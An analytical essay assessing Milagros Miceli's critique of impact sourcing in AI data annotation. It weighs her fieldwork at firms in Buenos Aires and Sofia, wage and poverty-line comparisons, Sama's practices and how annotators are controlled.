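# Milagros Miceli's critique of impact sourcing in AI data work

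## What is impact sourcing, and what does Miceli say is wrong with it?

Impact sourcing is outsourcing to firms that deliberately hire people from poor or marginalised groups and present this as a social benefit. The name dates from around 2011, when these firms mostly did data entry and digitisation. Many of them now label data for AI. The sociologist Milagros Miceli did fieldwork inside two such firms in 2019, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and has criticised the model since. She argues that the firms use their workers' poverty to keep wages low and workers obedient, and that the jobs do not lead to better ones.

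### Data work and who sells it

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have to prepare. To train a self-driving car to recognise pedestrians, for instance, people mark the pedestrians, cars and pavements in thousands of street images. This is called data annotation. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, use the wider term "data work" for collecting, sorting, labelling and checking data. At the company they studied in Buenos Aires, workers photographed their own identity cards, doctored some of the copies, and then labelled the pictures as authentic or fake so that a client's model could learn the difference.

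The client (the company that orders the data and writes or approves the instructions) has two main ways to buy this labour. A labour platform is a website that hands out small paid tasks to people working from home and manages them largely by software. A business process outsourcing (BPO) company carries out part of another company's operations under contract, using its own managers and workforce. For workers, the main difference is supervision. On a platform, an algorithm scores their answers and can close their accounts, while a BPO company has team leaders, reviewers and a quality department. BPO companies charge clients a good deal more per piece, but the machine-learning practitioners whom Miceli and Posada interviewed all said they got better data for the money, partly because the same team stays on a project and they can talk to its manager.

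An impact sourcing firm is usually a business process outsourcing (BPO) company with a rule about whom it hires. The founding definition comes from the Rockefeller Foundation's *Job Creation Through Building the Field of Impact Sourcing* (2011), a working paper produced for the foundation by the consultancy Monitor Group. The paper defines impact sourcing as employing people at the "base of the pyramid", who live on less than $3,000 a year in local purchasing power, to provide "high-quality, information-based services" to clients at home and abroad. Monitor estimated that the field employed about 144,000 people in 2010 and had $4.5 billion in revenue, of which about $1.2 billion went to workers as income. It applied the definition loosely, counting a call centre in South London that favoured hard-to-employ applicants and firms in rural India that hired university graduates in places with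 few jobs.

### The industry's case

Advocates of impact sourcing focus on people whom ordinary employers turn away. They argue that someone with little schooling and no formal work history may be unable to get an office job at any wage, so a first one is worth more than its pay because it makes a second possible. BSR, a sustainability organisation for businesses, ran a now-closed coalition of impact sourcing companies. In *Global Impact Sourcing Coalition*, BSR promises workers a "first step onto a career ladder that leads to economic self-sufficiency".

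*Samasource*, a case study by the coalition Solutions for Youth Employment (S4YE), describes a Rockefeller-funded project in Kenya. Samasource, now called Sama, is based in San Francisco and has large offices in East Africa. For this project, it looked for applicants who earned less than $8 a day in the informal economy, had little or no formal work experience, and could pass a short English test. It added the test after an early cohort, which included people who had dropped out of primary school, had an 80% failure rate. Trainees attended class six hours a day for ten days. The firm gave them free childcare, interview clothes and travel money, then hired some for its own annotation projects and sent others to partner firms. S4YE reports that incomes rose from under $2 a day to $8, and that 85% of those who left went on working or studying. Of the leavers who worked, 98% had formal jobs.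 These numbers come from the firm's own monitoring, largely surveys of its current and former workers, so they don't show how many of these people would have found work anyway.

Sama describes its purpose in similar terms. Heather Gadonniex, then new to the firm, wrote in Sama's *The Ethical AI Supply Chain* of "dignified digital work", a living wage, and experience that people could use to "launch long-term careers".

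Impact sourcing is also pitched to clients on price. Monitor's consultants wrote that an impact sourcing firm can typically do the work for 40% less than an established urban BPO company, partly because its workers cost less to employ. They interviewed 21 customers or customers' agents and concluded that few bought to support a social cause. Most wanted savings, and the impact sourcing label helped only once price and quality were right. BSR's *Our Challenge to Businesses*, a call for companies to hire 100,000 impact sourcing workers by 2020, also lists among the benefits that suppliers "save costs compared with traditional workers".

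Some people in international development had misgivings about impact sourcing before Miceli published her critique. Meyers, Minic and colleagues (2017), in *The Nexus of Microwork and Impact Sourcing*, looked at firms that hire disadvantaged young people for tasks that take seconds or minutes. They thought the model could open important opportunities, but listed low wages, irregular work and meager social benefits among its risks. They also found that firms win contracts on low cost, often with limited attention to who does the work, and noted that several donors had already moved their money to less controversial schemes.

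### Miceli's argument

Miceli is a sociologist and computer scientist. Her staff profile at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), *Milagros Miceli*, lists her as Research Lead at DAIR and head of a unit on data, algorithmic systems and ethics at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany. For her dissertation, *Whose Truth?* (2022), she studied BPO companies in Argentina and Bulgaria. In it, she argues that clients decide what a label means, because precarious conditions and local economic crises keep workers obedient. She treats jobs and pay as part of the explanation for why data looks the way it does.

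Her definition of impact sourcing differs slightly from the industry's. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes it as a branch of outsourcing that employs poor and vulnerable people "to provide information-based services at very competitive prices". This drops "high-quality" from the 2011 wording and adds the price, which is fair, since Monitor's consultants rested their business case on the 40%. A later Rockefeller Foundation report, *Impact Sourcing*, lists cost savings for clients alongside formal jobs for workers. Miceli and Posada's 2022 definition is similar, in that firms hire from poor groups both to offer them "a chance in the labor market" and to sell at lower prices. Miceli and the industry therefore largely agree about what the firms do. "Competitive" must mean competitive with other BPO companies, since Miceli and Posada say that platforms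 are cheaper still.

The fullest criticism of this is in the discussion section of *The Data-Production Dispositif*. *Dispositif* is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for a network of talk, practices, people and objects that makes a certain order seem natural. Prisons and academia are examples. In data work, the network includes the instructions, the labelling software, the performance metrics, and the poverty of the places where clients buy labour. Miceli and Posada argue that its goal is to create a particular type of worker. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

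Companies recruit people who have few other options and call it a mission, "often under the premise of 'bringing jobs to marginalized populations'". The Buenos Aires company even prefers to turn away candidates who could find work elsewhere. No advocate of impact sourcing would dispute this description, because they are proud of selecting workers this way.

But workers who cannot get another desk job are also cheap to hire, because they have little bargaining power. Miceli and Posada write that it is no coincidence that the platforms they studied set up in Venezuela during a deep crisis, or that the Argentine company recruited in poor neighbourhoods. On this reading, the hiring rule that a firm advertises as its social contribution also lowers its costs. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended the firm's pay by telling the BBC in 2018 that it was critical "to not pay wages that would distort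 local labor markets" (quoted in Perrigo 2022, *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, an investigation for TIME). Local wages are low for the same reason that the workers have few alternatives, so Janah's defence and Miceli's objection are about the same fact.

Workers' dependence on the job then partly replaces supervision. People who cannot afford to lose the job follow instructions that seem odd or wrong to them, and reviewers and metrics catch those who do not. Most of Miceli's research concerns this link between dependence and obedience, because whatever workers don't challenge goes into the data.

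Miceli and Posada also write that data workers are "not offered opportunities to rise socially or professionally", whether in salary or in education. They argue that work without a sustainable future cannot be "dignifying", which is close to a direct reply to the language used by firms like Sama.

Miceli and the industry really contradict each other only on this last point. A job can pay badly and demand obedience because its holder has no alternatives, and still be the best job that person has ever had. Miceli and Posada partly concede this when they write that platforms and BPO companies have let many workers get round the limits of their local labour markets. Finding out whether the job leads to a better one would require following people after they leave, which was not part of the 2022 study. The passage also covers outsourced data workers in general. Three of the four sites in the paper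 are platforms, and only ten of the forty or so workers interviewed came from an impact sourcing firm. Some of the harshest evidence behind the passage, such as closed accounts and lost earnings, therefore concerns people who were never promised a career.

Miceli's tone hardened between the two papers. In 2020 she and her co-authors took care not to accuse anyone. They wrote that clients skip ethical checks because the checks cost money, but that this "does not mean that detrimental intentions guide clients", and in the discussion they said the same of everyone involved. They described the Sofia company as "committed to fair payment", and mainly recommended that clients and annotation companies record who chose the labels and who settled disagreements. By 2022 Miceli and Posada wanted to dismantle the dispositif "as we know it today". Their plain-language summary, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's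 *The data-production dispositif*, calls what should be dismantled a "system of exploitation".

The demands are milder than the verb suggests. Miceli and Posada want clients to tell workers what the data is for, to improve their conditions and treat them as assets, and to open a channel for objections. For each demand, they explain how a client might benefit, usually by getting better data. They do not ask anyone to close a firm. They also do not retract the earlier remark about intentions, and strictly they don't need to, since a system can exploit people without anyone wanting it to. But when they write that the arrangement is "designed to" reach cheap labour and profit from precarious conditions, they come much closer to alleging a purpose than Miceli did in 2020.

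### The Noema essay

In October 2022 Miceli put a broader version of the case to general readers in the magazine Noema, writing with Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver and organiser, and Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR. Their article, *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, argues that ending the exploitation of labour should be central to AI ethics, ahead of the field's usual concern with biased data and transparent models.

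The essay never uses the term "impact sourcing". Its closest discussion is a paragraph on companies that make sure to hire refugees, prisoners and others with few job options, often as contractors through third-party firms. Williams and her co-authors write that more employers should hire people from such groups, but that it is unacceptable to do so "in a predatory manner, with no protections". This description fits some of Miceli's own cases better than others. The Sofia company relied mostly on freelancers, but the Buenos Aires company gave its annotators regular salaries and benefits.

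Much of the essay has little to do with annotation. One long passage covers Amazon, where drivers buckled their seat belts behind their backs because fastening and unfastening them up to 300 times a day put them behind schedule. Another covers content moderators, who decide which posts and videos a social media site should remove. Two of the figures about pay and pressure concern moderators at Sama, and both come from TIME.

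In Noema, Williams and colleagues write that the exploited workers behind AI earn "as little as $1.46/hour after tax", without naming a place or an employer. Perrigo had published that figure in February 2022, in an investigation that drew on payslips, as the take-home pay of Facebook moderators whom Sama had hired within Kenya. Colleagues from abroad took home about $2.20, based on a 45-hour week. Sama replied that it paid moderators three times the Kenyan minimum wage. Two weeks after the investigation, TIME reported that Sama was raising moderators' pay by between 30% and 50%, bringing the lowest pay to around $2.20 an hour. The figure was therefore about seven months out of date when Noema published it. It also fits poorly in a critique of impact sourcing, because Sama recruited moderators across Africa for the languages they spoke, and at least one of them, Daniel Motaung, was a university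 graduate.

The other is the rule that moderators must judge a video within 50 seconds, however long or disturbing it is. Perrigo uses nearly the same words at one point, but he describes a weekly review that compared each moderator's average handling time with a 50-second target. Because the target applied to an average, a moderator could spend somewhat longer on a hard case by making up the time on others. Employees told him that the target varied between 36 and 70 seconds with workload and staffing. A moderator who stayed too slow could expect a reprimand and then removal from the Facebook contract to a training programme, and one moderator believed he could eventually lose his job. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it asked contractors to let moderators take the time they needed.

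Williams and colleagues propose organising workers across borders as a remedy. Unlike the 2020 advice about documentation, this puts the initiative with workers instead of clients. They suggest that data labellers in Argentina could learn from content moderators who were unionising in Kenya. Well-paid engineers, whom companies are more afraid to lose, could speak up for the contractors below them, as members of the Alphabet Workers Union do at Google's parent company. Researchers could plan their studies with workers and share the results with them.

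Miceli's own fieldwork offers some support for this. Miceli and Posada report that annotators at the Buenos Aires company became permanent staff with a fixed salary because they had organised to demand it. Organising went less well at Sama in 2019, when Motaung, a South African, led more than a hundred colleagues in a demand for double pay. Perrigo reports that Sama dismissed him within weeks, after which he lost his work permit and had three weeks to leave Kenya. Sama said that there had been no strike and that it had dismissed staff for breaking workplace rules.

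Miceli has since acted on the research part of the proposal. She and Adio Dinika launched the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project funded by DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and TU Berlin. They say they did not want data workers to be merely participants in somebody else's study.

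## What did her fieldwork find about hiring and pay?

Miceli's evidence on hiring and pay comes mainly from several weeks she spent in mid-2019 at the Buenos Aires company and then the Sofia company. Both firms hired people whom other employers tend to avoid, but paid them in quite different ways. Workers at both were more content than her later criticism suggests.

### Two papers, one Argentine company

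For the 2020 paper, Miceli and colleagues did 24 interviews. They spoke to six people in Buenos Aires and eleven in Sofia, to four managers at larger firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, and to four staff of a Berlin computer vision company that buys labelled images. They also watched people work and sometimes joined in.

Miceli and her colleagues chose impact sourcing firms partly because they were the most willing to let a researcher in. The team also expected tensions over power to be easier to see where workers were vulnerable, and they call this a preconception. They did no fieldwork at ordinary BPO companies, so the study can't show whether impact sourcing firms treat workers better or worse than the rest of the industry.

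The 2022 paper drew on 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents, but only ten of the 41 workers Miceli and Posada interviewed worked at a BPO company. The other 31 worked on platforms in Venezuela, and the researchers found them through Facebook and Discord groups during the pandemic. The remaining 14 interviews were with six managers and eight people from companies that order data.

The 2020 and 2022 papers study the same BPO company, called S1 in the first and Alamo in the second. Both describe a project manager called Natalia, a quality assurance analyst called Nati and a reviewer called Elisabeth, and both report pay of $1.70 an hour in 2019. Miceli's lecture slides, *There Is No “AI” Without Data Work*, also list a single Argentine BPO company among her sites. The headcount differs, with about 200 data workers in the 2020 paper and about 400 in the 2022 paper, perhaps because the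 company grew or because the two figures cover different offices. The papers also share some interview material, including the Sofia founder's explanation of why labels go wrong, which appears in both in nearly identical words. The 2022 paper therefore adds interviews and some later online fieldwork at the Buenos Aires company, but it doesn't independently confirm what Miceli had found there.

Management controlled access at both firms. Getting access in Buenos Aires took several months of enquiries and a signed non-disclosure agreement, which mostly covers clients' identities and the details of their models. Miceli signed another agreement in Sofia, where the founder also proposed the interviewees. Many of them spoke limited English. One annotator relied entirely on a coworker to translate and another did so partly, and Miceli and colleagues admit that some interviewees oversimplified their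 answers. Workers who are put forward by their boss and speak through a coworker may well keep complaints about pay to themselves.

Miceli could interview in Spanish in Buenos Aires, so language was no obstacle. But none of the six interviewees in the 2020 paper was only an annotator. They were the founder, a project manager, a team leader, the QA analyst and two annotators who also worked as reviewer and tech leader. The ten "data workers" in the 2022 paper are a broader group, but probably not all junior, because Miceli and Posada quote Natalia, the project manager, and their list of interviewees has no separate entry for managers at her company.

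### Hiring and contracts in Buenos Aires

In June 2019 the company occupied one floor of a building in central Buenos Aires. Its data workers were mostly young people from slums or very poor neighbourhoods in and around the city. Natalia, the project manager, told Miceli about the rule against candidates with other options, saying "we prefer not to hire that person and hire someone else". She didn't mention cost or discipline, and neither paper contains evidence that managers turned down such applicants to keep wages low.

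Those who were hired received a regular part-time or full-time salary at the legal minimum, with benefits. Being formally employed made these jobs worth more than their hourly rate. Miceli and Posada cite a 2020 government report that put unemployment at 10% and the share of employed people working off the books at 35%. Employers who don't register their staff avoid taxes and leave them without protection. Several interviewees came from families that had lived for generations on informal work such as cleaning and construction, so a declared job was unusual for them.

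Workers had won the fixed salary by organising, and in 2019 they were negotiating again. Elisabeth said they had asked for a better healthcare plan and the option of working from home. Data workers had to come in for fixed shifts because the company didn't let them take laptops out of the office, while management and every other department could work remotely on at least some days. The company agreed to remote work in 2020, though Miceli and Posada think the pandemic probably contributed. They don't report what became of the healthcare plan. Still, workers who depended heavily on this job were clearly able to bargain over it, and they won at least one substantial concession.

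### Piece pay in Sofia

The Sofia company was much smaller. In July 2019 it had ten active projects, three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers. It worked only with refugees and migrants from the Middle East and favoured women among them. The freelancers mostly worked from home with flexible hours, on their own laptops or the company's. The company paid them per picture, or sometimes per annotation, at rates that varied with the project and its difficulty.

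Most interviewees were satisfied with the pay and flexibility, but many also wanted steadier work and income. Miceli and colleagues don't report pay rates or working hours, so readers can't calculate hourly earnings.

Under piece pay, hourly earnings depend on how long each task takes. In one project, freelancers outlined the damage in photographs of cars, which was slow work. When the outlines weren't good enough, Ali, the annotator who managed the project, sometimes called people into the office to work on them together for a few hours. Miceli and colleagues don't mention whether the company paid for that time. Several annotators, especially in Sofia, also said that deadlines were often so tight they were hard to meet.

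The two firms therefore shared a hiring policy but paid their workers differently. In a month with few orders, the Buenos Aires company still had to pay its staff their salaries, while the freelancers in Sofia earned less. "Impact sourcing" describes roughly whom a firm hires, but not the conditions under which it employs them.

### Was the pay below the poverty line?

Miceli and colleagues write that the Buenos Aires salaries left workers "way below the poverty line". They give no figures for this, but readers can check the claim.

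At $1.70 an hour, a month of 160 hours comes to about $272. Poverty lines and the minimum wage are in pesos, so pesos are better for the comparison. Argentina's minimum wage council, the Consejo Nacional del Empleo, la Productividad y el Salario Mínimo, Vital y Móvil, set the minimum at 12,500 pesos a month for full-time work from 1 March 2019. That equals $272 at about 46 pesos to the dollar, which is close to the exchange rate at the time.

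Argentina's national statistics institute calculates the poverty lines for Greater Buenos Aires. The Dirección de Estadística de la Provincia de Tucumán's *Valorización de la Canasta Básica Alimentaria y la Canasta Básica Total* (2019) reproduces them next to its own figures for Tucumán. The institute prices a month's basic food for one adult, which cost 4,016 pesos in June 2019. It then multiplies this by the ratio of total spending to food spending in a reference population, about 2.5 that month, to cover non-food needs. For a household, it adds up the members' needs as fractions of an adult's.

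| Household | Poverty line, June 2019 (pesos a month) | Share covered by one full-time minimum wage | Share covered by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult | 10,080 | 124% | – |
| Woman of 35, her son of 18 and her mother of 61 | 24,798 | 50% | 101% |
| Couple in their thirties with children of 6 and 8 | 31,148 | 40% | 80% |

The claim is wrong for someone who worked full time and supported only herself, because she earned 12,500 pesos, about a quarter more than the poverty line. That margin wasn't comfortable, since payroll deductions came out of it and fast-rising prices cut it from 34% in March to 21% in July. At the council's hourly minimum of 62.50 pesos, 160 hours of work would have brought in 10,000 pesos, just short of the line. Anyone on a half-time contract fell well below it.

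For a family living on one of these salaries, "way below" is accurate. The government answered such comparisons by saying that the minimum wage isn't meant to support a family. Notife's *El Gobierno fijó por decreto el salario mínimo de $12.500*, a news report on the decision that set the wage, quotes a senior official who stressed that it was for a single worker without children. The family poverty line assumed a household that received child allowances and had two parents able to earn. But even two full-time minimum wages, before allowances, left a family of four about 20% short of that line in June 2019.

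The right comparison for the company's workers depends on whom they lived with, which neither paper reports. They were mostly young, so some may have had nobody to support. But Nati and her mother, a cleaner whose boss had replaced her, had lost their jobs at about the same time, so Nati's salary probably had to cover more than her own needs. In the 2022 paper, Miceli and Posada call the wages low but omit the poverty line.

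### Satisfaction and promotion

Miceli and Posada report that all the Buenos Aires interviewees were satisfied with the job, despite low pay and tiring tasks like content moderation, because the company treated them better than earlier employers had. Many were proud to have a desk job, which they said had "a different status". One interviewee, Nati, was surprised to be at a friendly workplace for once and said, "Now I have a desk, a future, and I feel appreciated".

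Miceli and Posada deserve some credit for printing this, since it doesn't help their case, but it is weaker evidence for the company than it looks. The interviewees still worked there, and the study did not include people who had left in frustration. The hiring rule also affects the answers. If a company turns away applicants who could find something better, almost everyone it hires will be better off than before and will tell an interviewer so, probably even at a somewhat lower wage.

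The evidence on promotion fits less well with Miceli and Posada's statement that data workers have no opportunities to rise in salary or education. Nati started as an annotator, quickly became a reviewer and then moved to the QA department as an analyst. Others also did more than basic labelling. Elisabeth reviewed other people's work, and Noah, whom the 2020 paper lists as an annotator and tech leader, is a team leader in the 2022 paper. In Sofia, Ali managed projects as well as annotating. Workers also received some education. The Buenos Aires company was expanding to Brazil and other foreign markets and had to train its workers in Portuguese and English, and its largest client spent considerable time and money training them for each project.

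The sentence makes no exceptions, though it could be defended as a generalization, since most data workers will never become QA analysts. The company had about 200 data workers in four teams, each with one project manager and a few team leaders and tech leaders, so most annotators could not have moved up even if all of them deserved to. Neither paper reports how many people the company promoted or how much more they earned afterwards.

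Miceli may have had more material on this than she published. The codes she and her colleagues used to sort their 2020 interviews included chances of promotion, training that might help in future jobs, and how the job had changed people's lives, but the findings in their paper are almost entirely about who decides what a label means.

### What counts as fair pay?

Much of the disagreement over these wages is about which standard to judge them by. Defenders compare the pay with what workers could otherwise earn locally. Some, like Sama's founder Leila Janah, add that paying much more would upset the local economy. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, call this argument a myth. They argue that miserable wages are unjust wherever people live, and that pay should depend on the work and "the value it generates". Their example is ChatGPT, for which contractors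 in the United States earned $15 an hour while workers in Kenya earned less than $2 for similar tasks.

When the Data Workers' Inquiry launched in 2024, Miceli said people should stop asking whether $2 an hour is a lot of money in Kenya or Venezuela and ask instead why tech giants with billions in revenue don't pay more. Ingo Dachwitz quotes her in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, an interview for the German news site netzpolitik.org.

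Paying people according to the value of their work can differ from paying them according to the client's wealth. A label may be worth as much to a struggling start-up as to Google, but only Google can easily pay more for it. The difference matters in Buenos Aires, where most clients were large local or regional companies in fields such as media, oil and technology. Miceli told Dachwitz that the clients in all her earlier studies, including the Argentine one, were in the United States and the EU, which doesn't fit her 2020 paper. In the same interview she included Argentina's $1.70 in a description of people who are paid by the task and have no labour rights, although the Buenos Aires staff were salaried.

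Comparing wages with local alternatives also produces odd results. The Venezuelan platform workers earned about $20 a week on average when, by their account, the legal minimum wage was about $1 a month. The platforms were therefore paying more than eighty times the local minimum, while the Buenos Aires company paid exactly the minimum. Yet few people would call the platforms the better employer, since they could ban workers without explanation and keep the money those workers had already earned. Once a country's wages have collapsed, almost any payment in dollars beats the alternatives, so the comparison is not much use as a test of fairness.

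The warning about upsetting local economies also seems weak for a firm of this size. A company with a few hundred workers, all earning the legal minimum or not much more, could raise wages a good deal without noticeably affecting a metropolitan area of well over ten million people. Losing contracts is a more serious worry. Monitor's consultants found in 2011 that customers chose impact sourcing mainly to save money, so a firm that doubled its wages might have fewer jobs to offer. Williams and Miceli don't discuss this risk. They could reply that clients already pay more for BPO work than for platform work because the data is better, but nobody in these studies tested how much more clients would pay.

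A job can be better than all of a worker's alternatives and still be exploitative. In an invented example, a woman can earn $1.20 an hour in informal work, and an hour of her labelling is worth $6 to a client after the annotation firm's other costs. Any wage between those two figures leaves everyone better off. The actual wage depends largely on who can more easily refuse the deal, and someone with no other offer may have to accept $1.70. She gains 50 cents an hour, and the firm and its client share the other $4.30. Philosophers call this mutually advantageous exploitation. The complaint is that the split is unfair, and her being better off than before doesn't answer it.

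Advocates of impact sourcing can reasonably reply that a client that pays its own staff in Berlin to label images does nothing for anyone in a Buenos Aires slum, yet nobody accuses it of exploiting them. It seems strange to think worse of a client that offers poor people a badly paid job than of one that offers them nothing. Miceli would presumably answer that only the client that hires them profits from their poverty. Showing that this happened in Buenos Aires would require knowing what clients paid for an hour of work and who kept the difference between that and the worker's wage, and neither paper has those figures. Monitor's estimate for the whole field in 2010 implies that about 27% of revenue reached workers as income, but that was before impact sourcing firms did much labelling for AI.

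Williams and Miceli also write that data workers' wages leave them unable to plan ahead or pay for their children's education, and that this keeps families poor. If they are right, even someone who judges the pay only against local alternatives has a reason to object. Testing this claim requires a comparison with similar people who never got the job. Miceli didn't have one, but a randomised trial at Sama did.

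## How is the work controlled, and why do annotators seldom question it?

Miceli's complaint goes beyond low pay to the fact that annotators hardly ever object to doubtful labels. Her papers give two explanations. In 2020, she and her co-authors argued that annotators accept the client's labels because the labels seem natural to them. By 2022, she and Posada had added poverty and the fear of losing the job. Both explanations could be true, but most of the evidence for fear comes from platforms, which work differently from impact sourcing firms.

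### From the instructions to the finished labels

At the Buenos Aires company, an order often arrives as an emailed PDF. An area manager passes it to a project manager, who puts together a team and works closely with its leader. (The largest client drafts its instructions jointly with the company's project managers and team leaders.) The team then meets for what the company calls "criteria alignment". A QA analyst told Miceli and Posada that the point is to "see that we all think in the same way".

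Annotators then label the images, and reviewers confirm or correct the labels. Clients usually also choose the software, which lists the permitted labels in a drop-down menu that annotators normally can't add to. An annotator who is unsure about a label asks a reviewer, who asks the team leader, who asks the QA department, which asks the client. The Sofia company had fewer layers. Ali, the annotator who also managed projects, checked pictures every day and answered questions on Slack, and the founder, Eva, did the final check. At both companies, Miceli and colleagues found that annotators mostly took their doubts to a superior instead of settling them among themselves. Some large clients also check the firms by ordering the same labels from several of them and comparing the results, or by hiring outside consultants.

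Miceli and colleagues asked people at both companies, and managers at larger ones, to define "quality". They all gave some version of "doing what the client expects". On the buyer's side, an engineer at a German computer vision company similarly told Miceli and Posada that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines."

There is a good technical reason for annotators to label alike. If half a team labels SUVs as cars and the other half gives them a separate label, a model trained on this data gets contradictory answers for the same kind of vehicle. Nobody can measure its accuracy properly either, because any prediction for an SUV will conflict with some of the test labels. A team therefore needs a common rule, even a fairly arbitrary one. Miceli and colleagues worry about standards that companies set purely for profit, but they don't call standardisation harmful in itself.

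Quality assurance compares the labels with the instructions, so it can't catch a mistake in the instructions. If a client's list of ethnic groups makes no sense, annotators who all apply it faithfully will still get excellent scores. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff argue more generally that "ground truth", the reference data for training and testing models, depends on choices that people made and often didn't report.

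### Scores

The Buenos Aires company measured its annotators closely. In 2019 Noah said his project had three metrics for individual performance and would soon have a fourth. They mostly counted errors and work the client had sent back. *Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the QA department turned such figures into a "scoreboard" of everyone's performance that the whole company could see. According to *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021), somebody from outside the team recorded the percentage of right and wrong answers. The company wrote down who had made a mistake even if the team corrected it before the client noticed.

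These numbers also helped to sell the service. Nati, the QA analyst, said that if the company offered clients valuable QA data, "they will probably buy more hours from us". Clients received a monthly report summarizing the metrics. Some insisted on having it but never looked at it. The company sometimes also shared individual workers' scores with clients to show transparency. Miceli and Posada don't report what clients did with those scores.

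Miceli's dissertation describes data workers as subject to "continuous surveillance". At the Buenos Aires company, this seems to have meant counting errors and output, as many call centres do. Noah said the counts also showed where a team needed more support. Unusually, if an annotator thinks an instruction is wrong and labels a picture as she sees it, this is recorded as her mistake.

### Three projects

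In one project in Sofia, three annotators labeled photos that looked like they came from people's phones, including selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat. A local computer vision company wanted the pictures for a facial recognition model. It emailed instructions to draw a box around each face and label it by sex, age group and ethnicity. The ethnicities were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. This list has no obvious category for a Nigerian, or for people from the Middle East like the annotators themselves, unless they count as Caucasian.

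Ali found none of this difficult. When the researcher said she would struggle to tell whether someone was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" Nobody on the team had asked him any questions about the project. Eva considered the project one of her company's most "controversial" but doubted that her clients would spend time or money on such concerns. Anna, an intern who was assessing the company's social impact, suspected that clients "would prefer an outsourcing company that doesn't ask too many questions". She had never heard the refugees raise the matter and thought it was perhaps too complicated to explain to them across a language barrier.

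Ali's limited English also affects the evidence, because Ali may have thought the researcher was asking how to follow the instructions when she wanted to know whether the categories made sense. Miceli and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed, so readers can't tell whether the task was as easy as it felt.

Workers did ask questions about the project with identity documents in Buenos Aires. The client, a large e-commerce corporation, wanted to train a model to spot fake documents, and workers had to supply their relatives' documents as well as their own. One manager said that managers had to persuade them that nobody would use the documents "for anything bad", but could say little about the client's plans because the company had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The workers signed consent forms, and the company used a special interface with extra security. Miceli and Posada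 mention no consent forms for the relatives, and they don't say whether anyone refused to take part or what would have happened to someone who did.

This is probably the most troubling of the three projects, and it doesn't fit the idea that workers accept everything as natural, because these workers said they were uneasy. Managers reassured them, but the workers couldn't check what they were told because the information they needed was confidential.

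In the third project, the Buenos Aires company had to count and classify the vehicles in video footage of a gas station. Unusually, the client had set no categories. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and Nati started on an hour of video, and some of them soon lost count. They agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as annotators suggested them and the team leader and Nati approved. They were unsure whether an ambulance should have its own category, and Elisabeth, the reviewer, said they weren't used to "this kind of ambiguity". To deal with it, Nati said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". In what seems to be the same project, the team also debated which Spanish names for vehicles the client would consider neutral, since it didn't want Argentine idioms.

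Miceli and colleagues take this as a sign of how deeply the team had internalized the client's authority, because the team asked what the client would want instead of what the video contained. But the project was a trial in which the client had given the same job to several companies and planned to sign a contract with the best. Anyone bidding for a contract tries to guess what the customer wants. A video also has no single correct number of vehicle types. Whether an ambulance needs its own category depends on how the count will be used, so asking about the client's purpose was a sensible way to decide.

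### Do the labels seem natural?

The 2020 explanation uses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a way of classifying people and things so successfully that everyone takes it for the way the world is. This works only if people accept the authority as legitimate and overlook that it could have classified things differently. Bourdieu calls such classifications arbitrary, meaning that they serve the interests of whoever is in charge, not that they are random. Miceli and colleagues argue that annotators take for granted that the labels are obvious and that managers and clients know best.

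Many interviewees called the labels self-evident. The most telling example is Elisabeth, who had been entirely sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it. She concluded that "I had been wrong all along", though she could have decided that the instructions were unclear. She had changed her mind about the right answer rather than simply giving in. However, if the right answer is whatever the client wants, the client is the authority on it.

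Much of the other evidence has a more ordinary explanation. Most labels in this work are uncontroversial, and people find a label like "dented car door" obvious because it is accurate. Some interviewees also held that "the one who is paying" has the right to decide. This is a fairly clear view of a commercial relationship, and people can hold it without mistaking the client's categories for facts of nature.

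Eva's case is particularly hard for the theory to explain. Her company took a different client's order for pictures of faces from five ethnic groups, although she said it was "very debatable" whether those five could classify people around the world. She said of the phone pictures, "we usually obey everything that they say". Symbolic power doesn't explain her obedience, because she saw that the categories were questionable. The poverty that Miceli and Posada later emphasised doesn't explain it either, since she ran the company. She needed clients, and any supplier might have done the same.

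### Are workers afraid to object?

Miceli and Posada's 2022 explanation allows for annotators who see that a label is wrong and apply it anyway. In the dispositif they describe, the instructions define the right answer, the menu contains no alternatives, scores reveal who deviates, and poverty makes a bad score dangerous. Annotators gradually learn what is expected of someone in their position and then no longer need to be told.

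There is strong evidence that workers on the Venezuelan platforms complied with clients because they could lose their accounts and earnings, not because they mistook the client's view for the truth. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech, said his clients wouldn't regard a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful. As a Latino he disagreed, but they would mark his work as wrong if he said so. Rodolfo said his platform expelled people who didn't complete a task exactly as it wanted. One set of instructions included a warning that people who gave poor answers would "be banned and not paid". Olivia had diabetes, paid for her own insulin and couldn't risk losing her only income.

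Miceli and Posada quote no one at the Buenos Aires company describing a similar fear. In their paper, they say that the written instructions there contained no explicit threats and that pressure came through reviews and evaluations. In their plain-language summary, however, they write that instruction documents at BPO companies "constantly remind workers that they can be reprimanded or fired". The paper is the better guide because it describes the documents in detail and attributes the threats to platforms.

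The Buenos Aires workers had also organised for fixed salaries and were openly bargaining over healthcare and remote work, which suggests they were not too frightened to speak. Fear may still have mattered, since a worker who bargains alongside her colleagues might be afraid to question a label on her own.

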